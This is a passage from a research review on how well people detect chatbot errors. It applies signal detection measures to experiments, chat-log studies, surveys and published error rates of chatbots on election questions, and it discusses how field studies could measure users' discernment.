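The effect also seems to occur with written claims. In a master's thesis, *Adaptive Intuitions in Complex Media Environments Shape Belief in Misinformation*, Orchinik (2024) randomly assigned people to a news feed with mostly true or mostly false headlines. People made more errors, and made them faster, on whichever kind was rarer, so those who had seen many true headlines were more likely to take a false one for true. The expectations they formed also carried over to new settings. A later version, *Adaptive Intuitions Shape Susceptibility to Misinformation*,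 repeated the experiment with payment and reached similar conclusions. It describes belief in misinformation as partly a by-product of a reasonable adaptation, since most news people see is accurate. Users of a mostly accurate chatbot could come to miss its occasional errors in the same way.

### Frequent errors and reliance on AI

In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 American adults ten attempts by an AI tool that drew diagrams from written instructions. The researchers set the number of failures at one, three or five. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves, with a reward of $0.50 if it produced the right diagram.

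| Failures seen | Average bid | Bid if the tool were expected to succeed equally often |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $0.27 | $0.45 |
| 30% | $0.24 | $0.35 |
| 50% | $0.21 | $0.25 |

The last column is the reward multiplied by the success rate in the demonstration. As failures became more common, bids fell by only 6 cents, while the average payoff would have fallen by 20 cents.

Participants had to write their own instructions for the tool. Doubts about those instructions could explain why even the first group bid so little, but they don't fully explain why the groups' bids differed so little. If such doubts had reduced everyone's expectations by the same proportion, from $0.45 to $0.27 in the first group, the other two groups should have bid $0.21 and $0.15. Participants therefore seem to have bid less when the failure rate was higher, but not by enough.

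A bid measures how willing someone is to use the tool at all. It doesn't show whether she would recognize a faulty diagram, so the experiment measures general trust rather than discernment.

Anthis and colleagues also varied which diagrams the tool got wrong. They expected failures on easy diagrams to discourage people more than failures on hard ones, but the average bids, $0.23 and $0.25, did not differ significantly. A participant who noticed the pattern could have bid less for the kind of diagram the tool got wrong and more for the other kind, which an average over all the diagrams would hide.

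The pattern of errors can matter a lot even when their share stays the same. In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, 46 people diagnosed imaginary patients with a cold, influenza or dengue fever, and could revise each diagnosis after seeing an AI's advice. They used two AI models. One was trained on equal numbers of cases of each disease, and the other mostly on dengue cases, so it diagnosed dengue too often. The researchers chose the patients so that each model was wrong exactly half the time.

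When either the participant's first answer or the AI's was right, participants rejected 58% of the balanced model's wrong advice and 45% of its right advice. With the model that favored dengue, they rejected 75% of the wrong advice and 88% of the right advice. These averages give a d' of 0.33 for the balanced model and −0.50 for the model that favored dengue, and a c of −0.04 and −0.92, respectively.

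The paper's explanation is that people noticed the model's bias and stopped relying on it even when it was right. The choice of patients may also have contributed. Participants had read that dengue was very rare in Europe, but it was common among the patients they saw with the dengue-heavy model. Someone who reasoned correctly from what they had read would have rejected much of the advice to diagnose dengue, and the study would have scored many of those decisions as false alarms.

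### A higher criterion or less attention

People may catch fewer errors over time because they have become more trusting or because they have stopped paying attention. Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025) point out in *Beyond detection rate* that studies of long, monotonous tasks often report only how many targets people find, which cannot separate these causes. The false alarm rate, or how often people flag correct answers as wrong, can help because it falls when people become more trusting (a higher criterion) and rises when their discernment weakens.

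Suppose the users who reject 60% of false answers and 22% of true ones later reject only 50% of the false ones. The table compares three possible reasons for the drop.

| | False answers rejected | True answers rejected | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 60% | 22% | 1.03 | 0.26 |
| Later, with a higher criterion | 50% | 15% | 1.03 | 0.51 |
| Later, with weaker discernment | 50% | 30% | 0.52 | 0.26 |
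| Later, accepting one answer in six without reading it | 50% | 18% | 0.90 | 0.45 |

The last row shows perhaps the most realistic form of inattention for chatbot users, because an answer nobody reads usually counts as accepted. This inattention looks much more like a higher criterion than weaker discernment, so a researcher who had only the two rates could easily conclude that these users had become more trusting, even though they judged the answers they read exactly as before.

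Skinner and Giesbrecht also warn about tasks with very few false alarms. If people reject almost no true answers at the start, the false alarm rate can hardly fall, so a higher criterion can look the same as lost discernment. A chatbot experiment would have this problem if all its true answers were obviously true.

Li, Hulleman and Wolfe's *Errors in visual search* summarizes earlier findings that people searching for rare targets give up sooner and also need more evidence before they report one. Giving up sooner is similar to skimming a chatbot's answer or not opening its sources.

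To check for inattention, Kosovicheva and colleagues mixed in clips unrelated to driving and asked whether each scene was indoors or outdoors. Participants got 98% of these right. The researchers also ran a version in which people could correct a response they had made by mistake. Drivers still missed 34% of rare hazards, compared with 18% of common ones, so habitual button-pressing does not explain the effect. Chatbot researchers could also check attention by including a few absurd answers that anyone who read them would reject.

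Dissanayake and colleagues tested whether a visible failure makes people more watchful afterward. Thirty-six people with at least basic Python skills completed six tasks with an AI coding agent. Some of the agent's code was correct, some visibly failed a test, and some contained a defect that the test did not reveal. Participants found and fixed 28 of the 71 hidden defects. For 34 of the 43 they missed, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5.

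Overall, participants caught about 40% of hidden defects whether or not they had already seen a visible failure. But they caught 12 of 24 when the hidden defect came immediately after the visible failure, and only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between.

This could mean that a failure makes people more careful only briefly. But the 11 tasks came from six participants, and some tasks were much harder than others, with success rates from 8% to 75%. The counts also add up to 13 caught defects, while the overall figure implies 14, and one defect out of 11 makes a noticeable difference. Because the comparison counts only caught defects, we can't tell from it whether people examined the code better after a failure or just became more suspicious of all of it.

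Participants spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the hidden defect and 5.8 minutes where they missed it. This may be because they caught defects by looking harder, but fixing a defect also takes time.

### How often experiments and real chatbots are wrong

Many experiments on chatbot errors used a far higher share of false answers than people would expect from a product they use every day. The next table compares those shares with error rates that testers measured in chatbots in 2026. The last column shows how bad a miss must be, relative to a false alarm, for the warning in the running example to be worthwhile if people can't check the answers.

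| | Share false | Required cost of a miss |
|---|---|---|
| **Experiments** | | |
| Nahar and colleagues | 67% | 0.3 times |
| Puppart and Aru | 50% | 0.6 times |
| Kim and colleagues (the chatbot Theta) | 50% | 0.6 times |
| Villavicencio and colleagues | 50% | 0.6 times |
| Pak and colleagues | 30% | 1.4 times |
| Vicente and Matute | 17% | 3.0 times |
| **Chatbots in 2026** | | |
| Election questions, at least one factual error | 36% | 1.1 times |
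| False narratives not correctly debunked | 25% | 1.8 times |
| Voting logistics, wrong or outdated | 14% | 3.7 times |
| Voting questions, could mislead a voter | 12% | 4.4 times |

In the first four experiments, blanket skepticism of this size would have led to more right decisions. With Nahar and colleagues' materials, someone who rejected every answer would have been right two thirds of the time. But with any of the four measured error rates, blanket skepticism of the same size would have led to fewer right decisions.

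Readers can use the separate rejection rates for true and false answers to recalculate a result for a different share of wrong answers, as in the table at the start of this section. This works only if people behave the same way when errors are rarer. The low-prevalence effect suggests that d' may stay fairly stable but the criterion may not. An experiment in which half the answers are false could therefore overestimate how many of the errors the same people would catch in ordinary use, especially if they get feedback after each judgment.

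Failure rates for chatbot products depend on what counts as a failure. Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) describes a study in which Forum AI asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions about the news. Nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained at least one factual error, though a long answer can contain a small error and still be right about what the user asked. When the standard also included bias and choice of sources, 90% of the answers about elections failed.

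ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box US elections* (2026) shows how much the definition of a wrong answer matters. ISD, a research organization that studies extremism and disinformation, found that 29% of responses to general voting questions in English were incomplete, inaccurate or outdated. More than half of those were only incomplete or unclear. The rest, 12% of all responses, could have misled someone about how to vote, which is closer to what a false answer means here. For more skepticism to help, a miss must be at least 4.4 times as harmful as a false alarm under the narrow definition, and 1.5 times under the broad one.

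The 14% comes from a test of seven chatbots on voting logistics that McQue reported in November 2026. The rate ranged from about one in ten for ChatGPT to one in three for Claude. Anthropic, which makes Claude, said some safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface, but the testers said they got comparable results on the website. If these differences are real, users of different chatbots need different criteria for the same question.

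How much skepticism helps also depends on the task. In NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), chatbots debunked false narratives about three quarters of the time. Caulfield, whom NPR interviewed, said an educator would be delighted if students did that well with a search engine. A user who rejects a chatbot's answer and uses a search engine instead may therefore not get a more accurate answer.

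The share of wrong answers also depends on what the user already knows. *Beyond AI advice* analyzed data in which the AI was wrong in 23% of all cases but in 38% of those where the person had first reached a different answer. Someone who disagrees with a chatbot therefore has more reason to doubt it than its average error rate suggests.

Considerable skepticism is justified for voting questions even at the lower error rates, because acting on a wrong answer is much worse than needlessly checking a right one. Two of the responses in ISD's test, both from the chatbot Muse Spark, gave Election Day as November 4, 2026. It was November 3, so a voter who relied on them would have arrived a day late. At a 14% error rate, checking an answer is worthwhile if the effort is less than about a seventh of the harm an undetected error would do. A few minutes on a state's official election website easily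 meets that test. Chatbots could make checking easier by linking to the site, but fewer than half did so in the nearly 1,000 AI answers about elections that the States United Democracy Center examined from the fall of 2025 and the winter of 2026.

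## What observation of ordinary use can and cannot show

In most experiments on chatbot errors, participants have to decide whether to accept each answer. Ordinary users seldom have to do this. Researchers can observe ordinary use instead, but then it is much harder to establish which answers were false and what users thought of them.

### When nobody asks for a verdict

*Automated Trust* (Levine, 2026) applies truth-default theory to AI. According to this theory, people do not consider whether something is true unless something prompts them to. An experimenter's question about accuracy is probably such a prompt. Experiments may therefore show how well people judge the accuracy of answers once they consider it, but not how often they consider it without being asked.

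Research on sharing news suggests that how well people appear to separate true from false can depend heavily on what they are asked. *Nudging Social Media toward Accuracy* describes experiments in which some people rated the accuracy of news posts and others said whether they would share the same posts. The first group often distinguished true posts from false ones very well, but truth had little effect on what the second group would share. *Accuracy prompts are a replicable and generalizable approach for reducing the spread* combined experiments in which some people saw a prompt about accuracy before saying what they would share. On a scale from 0 to 100, the gap between willingness to share true and false headlines was about 5 points without the prompt and 9 with it, mainly because people who saw the prompt were less willing to share false headlines.

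People's accuracy judgments and sharing decisions may differ partly because of how the questions are worded. Bell and Buchner (2024) found in *Question framing affects accurate-inaccurate discrimination in responses to sharing questions* that people's sharing decisions depended more on accuracy when the question asked them to answer to the best of their knowledge. People also share things for reasons other than truth, so sharing is an imperfect guide to how they treat chatbot answers.

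Suppose the users in the warning example reject 60% of false answers and 22% of true ones when asked about each answer. In ordinary use, they consider the truth of only some answers and accept the rest.

| | False answers rejected | True answers rejected | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asked about every answer | 60% | 22% | 1.03 | 0.26 |
| Consider a random quarter of answers | 15% | 5.5% | 0.56 | 1.32 |
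| Consider 40% of false answers and 10% of true ones | 24% | 2.2% | 1.31 | 1.36 |

Users reject fewer false answers and fewer true ones in ordinary use than in the experiment, so they make more misses and fewer false alarms. Their discernment appears worse if they consider answers at random, but better if false answers are much more likely to make them stop and think. Experiments therefore probably overstate the hit rate in ordinary use, while the error in d' is hard to predict.

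### What chat logs leave out

Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, studied 489,283 real chatbot answers together with the user's next message. In about three quarters of these pairs, the user was replying to a checkable claim or recommendation. A language model classified 28.7% of those replies as checking the answer ("What is your source?") or challenging it, and the rest as accepting it.

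Users question chatbots fairly often without a researcher asking them to. But Biswas and Lin did not test whether the answers were true, so a challenge could be a hit or a false alarm. The logs also don't show whether users opened a link or searched elsewhere. Someone who looked an answer up, found it was right and carried on would count as accepting it, just like someone who never doubted it.

The method also excludes the last answer in a conversation, because no message follows it. That may well be the answer the user acts on. The conversations had five classified pairs on average, so if each ended with a chatbot answer, about one answer in six is missing. A user who asks one question, believes a false answer and leaves does not appear in the data.

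Researchers can see more of what people do by watching them work. *Vibe Visualizing* (2026) reports only three attempts to verify the data among people with little experience of making charts who had ChatGPT make them. Participants mostly reacted after something seemed wrong, as truth-default theory would predict, and missed some errors.

### Students who used ChatGPT for a quiz

Zheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Do Students Rely on AI?*, came closer to measuring both error rates. In the fall of 2023, students at an American university worked on quizzes for their science, mathematics and economics courses. For 30 minutes, they used ChatGPT running GPT-4 in place of the fellow students who usually helped them. The researchers analyzed 315 conversations, each about one quiz question, from 182 students. They used GPT-4o to label whether ChatGPT's advice was correct, whether it was relevant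 to what the student had asked, and whether the student followed it. They did not ask the students to judge the advice.

The paper's categories need some sorting out. They depend partly on whether the student's final answer was right, so wrong advice that students followed appears in two places, as "inappropriate reliance" (13 cases) and "serendipitous success" (17). "Inappropriate reliance" is also the name for following correct but irrelevant advice and then failing. A note in the paper gives 46 cases of this, but the results table lists one, and only one fits the total of 315. Regrouping the table's counts gives:

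| ChatGPT's advice | Followed | Not followed | Share not followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 30 | 26 | 46% |
| Right and relevant | 131 | 81 | 38% |
| Right but irrelevant | 2 | 45 | 96% |

Students followed wrong advice in 30 of 56 conversations and ignored right, relevant advice in 81 of 212. If not following wrong advice counts as a hit and ignoring right advice counts as a false alarm, the hit rate is 46% and the false alarm rate is 38%, which gives a d' of 0.21 and a c of 0.20. A rough 95% interval for d' runs from −0.2 to 0.6. Counting the irrelevant advice as right would raise the false alarm rate to 49% and put d' just below zero, but that advice often contained nothing to follow. For example, one student asked whether "this" could be solved with L'Hôpital's rule, and ChatGPT replied that it needed to see the problem.

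Zheng and colleagues conclude that students did not rely on ChatGPT too much overall, partly because they more often failed after ignoring right advice (46 cases) than after following wrong advice (13). But students had nearly four times as many chances to ignore right, relevant advice as to follow wrong advice. Relative to those chances, the two failures were almost equally common, at 22% and 23%.

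The labels may also be unreliable. Students who followed advice labeled wrong got the quiz question right in 17 of 30 cases (57%), compared with 65 of 131 (50%) for those who followed advice labeled right and relevant. If the advice had been wrong on the point that mattered, following it should have made a right answer less likely. GPT-4o was instructed to label a conversation wrong if it contained any wrong answer from ChatGPT, so some students may have followed a correct part of the advice.

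It is also uncertain which students followed the advice. According to the instructions given to GPT-4o, this is usually hard to tell without knowing what the student was thinking. A student might not use a correct explanation because she already had her own method. In 35 of the 81 cases where students ignored correct, relevant advice, they solved the problem anyway. These counts are therefore weak evidence about discernment, even though they come from real coursework.

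### Signs of overreliance when errors are planted

In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) avoided the labeling problem by planting the errors themselves. They recorded the mouse and keyboard actions of 77 people who used a chatbot to rank items for survival on the moon or in a desert, summarize an article about sneezing and plan a trip to Copenhagen. They instructed the chatbot to give a wrong ranking, make 11 errors about the article and 20 about Copenhagen, and defend its errors if participants objected.

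| Task | Signs of high overreliance | Signs of low overreliance |
|---|---|---|
| Trip | Five or six copy or paste actions a minute, often with whole paragraphs | One to three a minute, sometimes with edits; reading the task first |
| Summary | Rapid scrolling, then copying or pasting a long passage | Reading the task first; small, precise edits |
| Ranking | Going back to the chatbot for each item; pausing, then questioning the chatbot | Reading the chatbot's answer, then ranking the items alone |

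The pause before questioning the chatbot is the most surprising sign, since it suggests people had doubts but took them to the same chatbot that had made the error. One participant reported that they explained the disagreement to the chatbot and its reply convinced them.

Liu and colleagues did not measure how participants treated true content. In the summary and trip tasks, the overreliance score was the share of planted errors that remained in the finished work. A participant who kept all the true advice and removed every error would score zero, but so would one who ignored the chatbot completely. Someone who pasted in a random half of its advice would keep about half the errors and look less overreliant than someone who pasted in everything, despite having no better discernment. In the ranking task, the score was based on how much worse people did with the chatbot than without it, so participants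 could again avoid a bad score by ignoring it.

The signs may therefore indicate how readily people accept chatbot text in general. Editing pasted text seems closer to discernment, but the researchers would have to show that the edits removed false claims more often than true ones. The score's denominator also includes every planted error, even those a participant never saw because she didn't ask about that topic.

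Some patterns came from only a few people, such as the nine who paused before questioning the chatbot. The conditions also differed somewhat from ordinary use, because participants had 15 minutes for each task and knew that their pay might fall if they didn't use the chatbot. After each task, they filled in a questionnaire whose first question was whether the system was deceptive, which could have made them more suspicious during the next task.

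### How people say they decide when to check

For *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025) surveyed 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, using mainly open-ended questions. Of the chatbot users, 38% said they always verified the answers, 51% said they did so selectively and 11% said they never did.

Other surveys give different impressions of how often people check answers. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) reported that only 14 of about 1,000 respondents said they always verified answers, and 39 said they never did. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) found that about three quarters of Americans who answered a question about checking said they did it at least some of the time. The samples and questions differed, but people may also overstate how often they check. Some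 of Ryser and colleagues' participants said they always verified answers, then admitted relying on chatbot summaries without question.

The reasons people gave for checking answers or not are more informative than the percentages. People checked more when a mistake would have serious consequences, as in university work, and less when they were only curious. They also considered whether they knew enough to judge the answer themselves and whether it seemed odd, and one participant combined all three.

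Checking answers when the stakes are high makes sense even for someone with no discernment. Checking only what seems odd is riskier, because plausible errors go unchecked. People who check this way may not learn how many errors they miss, and 14% of participants were unsure whether they had ever encountered a hallucination.

Ryser and colleagues conclude that people adjust their trust to the situation instead of becoming suspicious of everything. Their participants' accounts support this as a description of what people try to do, but to test whether it works, researchers would have to compare people's trust with the accuracy of the answers they received. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) analyzed right and wrong chatbot answers separately and found that people who trusted chatbots more did better when the chatbot was right and worse when it was wrong. This suggests a difference in criterion,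 as did Peters and Scharlau's experiments.

A survey can also create the doubt it is meant to measure. After seeing an example of a hallucination in the questionnaire, one participant wrote that she now felt insecure about every answer AI had ever given her.

### Why case reports cannot measure discernment

Case reports and complaint records contain errors that somebody eventually found. The database of legal cases that Blanchard and colleagues cite, for example, includes fabricated citations that lawyers missed and a judge or an opponent later exposed. It omits hits, where a lawyer recognized an invented citation and deleted it before filing, and misses that nobody checked. It also omits lawyers who dropped a genuine precedent because they distrusted the chatbot, and the many who correctly kept one. Without these numbers, we cannot calculate a hit rate or a false alarm rate. A rise in cases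 could mean that lawyers have become more careless, that more of them use chatbots, or that courts check citations more often.

### What a field measurement would need

To measure discernment in ordinary use, researchers must establish whether each sampled answer is true without relying on the user's reaction. They should label the answers people actually received, because a model's score on test questions can be a poor guide to how it performs with real users. Blanchard and colleagues describe a trial in which language models working alone identified relevant medical conditions in 94.9% of cases, but members of the public using them did so in fewer than 34.5%.

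Researchers also need a record of whether users accepted or checked each answer. Asking users whether they doubt an answer can make them doubt it, so researchers should ask only after the user has acted, and only about a random selection of answers. The random selection lets them see whether the questions change later behavior.

Finding enough false answers may be the hardest requirement. If 5% of answers are false, a sample of 1,000 contains about 50 false ones. If users reject 20 of those, the hit rate is 40%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 26% to 54%. Narrowing the interval to five percentage points on either side would take about 370 false answers, or 7,400 answers in total.

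Many conversations contain no factual claims to judge. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) checked 50 conversations and found only 12 responses with factual claims. Nine of them had at least one error, though many of the errors were small, such as a slightly inexact number. That left three entirely accurate responses for estimating a false alarm rate. Even if users had accepted all three, the true rate could easily have been 50%.

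### Planting errors or auditing a sample

Researchers who plant errors know exactly what is false, can include as many errors as they need, and can show everyone the same ones. But people may find planted errors easier or harder to notice than a chatbot's own mistakes. Liu and colleagues tried to make theirs plausible, but acknowledge that planted errors don't fully reproduce natural ones. Planting errors in a product people depend on could also harm users. Researchers would need users' consent and would have to correct the errors quickly, and asking for consent would warn users to expect errors.

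An audit of a random sample uses the chatbot's real errors, in their natural proportion, on questions people care about. Its main weakness is that even a low rate of labeling mistakes can badly distort the result when errors are rare. Suppose 50 of 1,000 answers are false, and the auditors find them all but wrongly mark 5% of the true answers as false. Nearly half the answers labeled false are then true. Users who reject 60% of false answers and 22% of true ones would appear to reject only 41% of the false ones, and their d' would fall from 1.03 to 0.56.

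Auditors could save work by using software to flag likely errors and checking a larger share of the flagged answers. They would still have to check a random sample of the rest and weight the results accordingly, or they would measure only how well people catch the kinds of error that software can find.

Researchers could also combine the two methods by planting a few harmless errors among the answers a group of volunteers receives and auditing a random sample of the group's other answers. If the volunteers reject planted and natural errors about equally often, later studies could use planted errors with more confidence.
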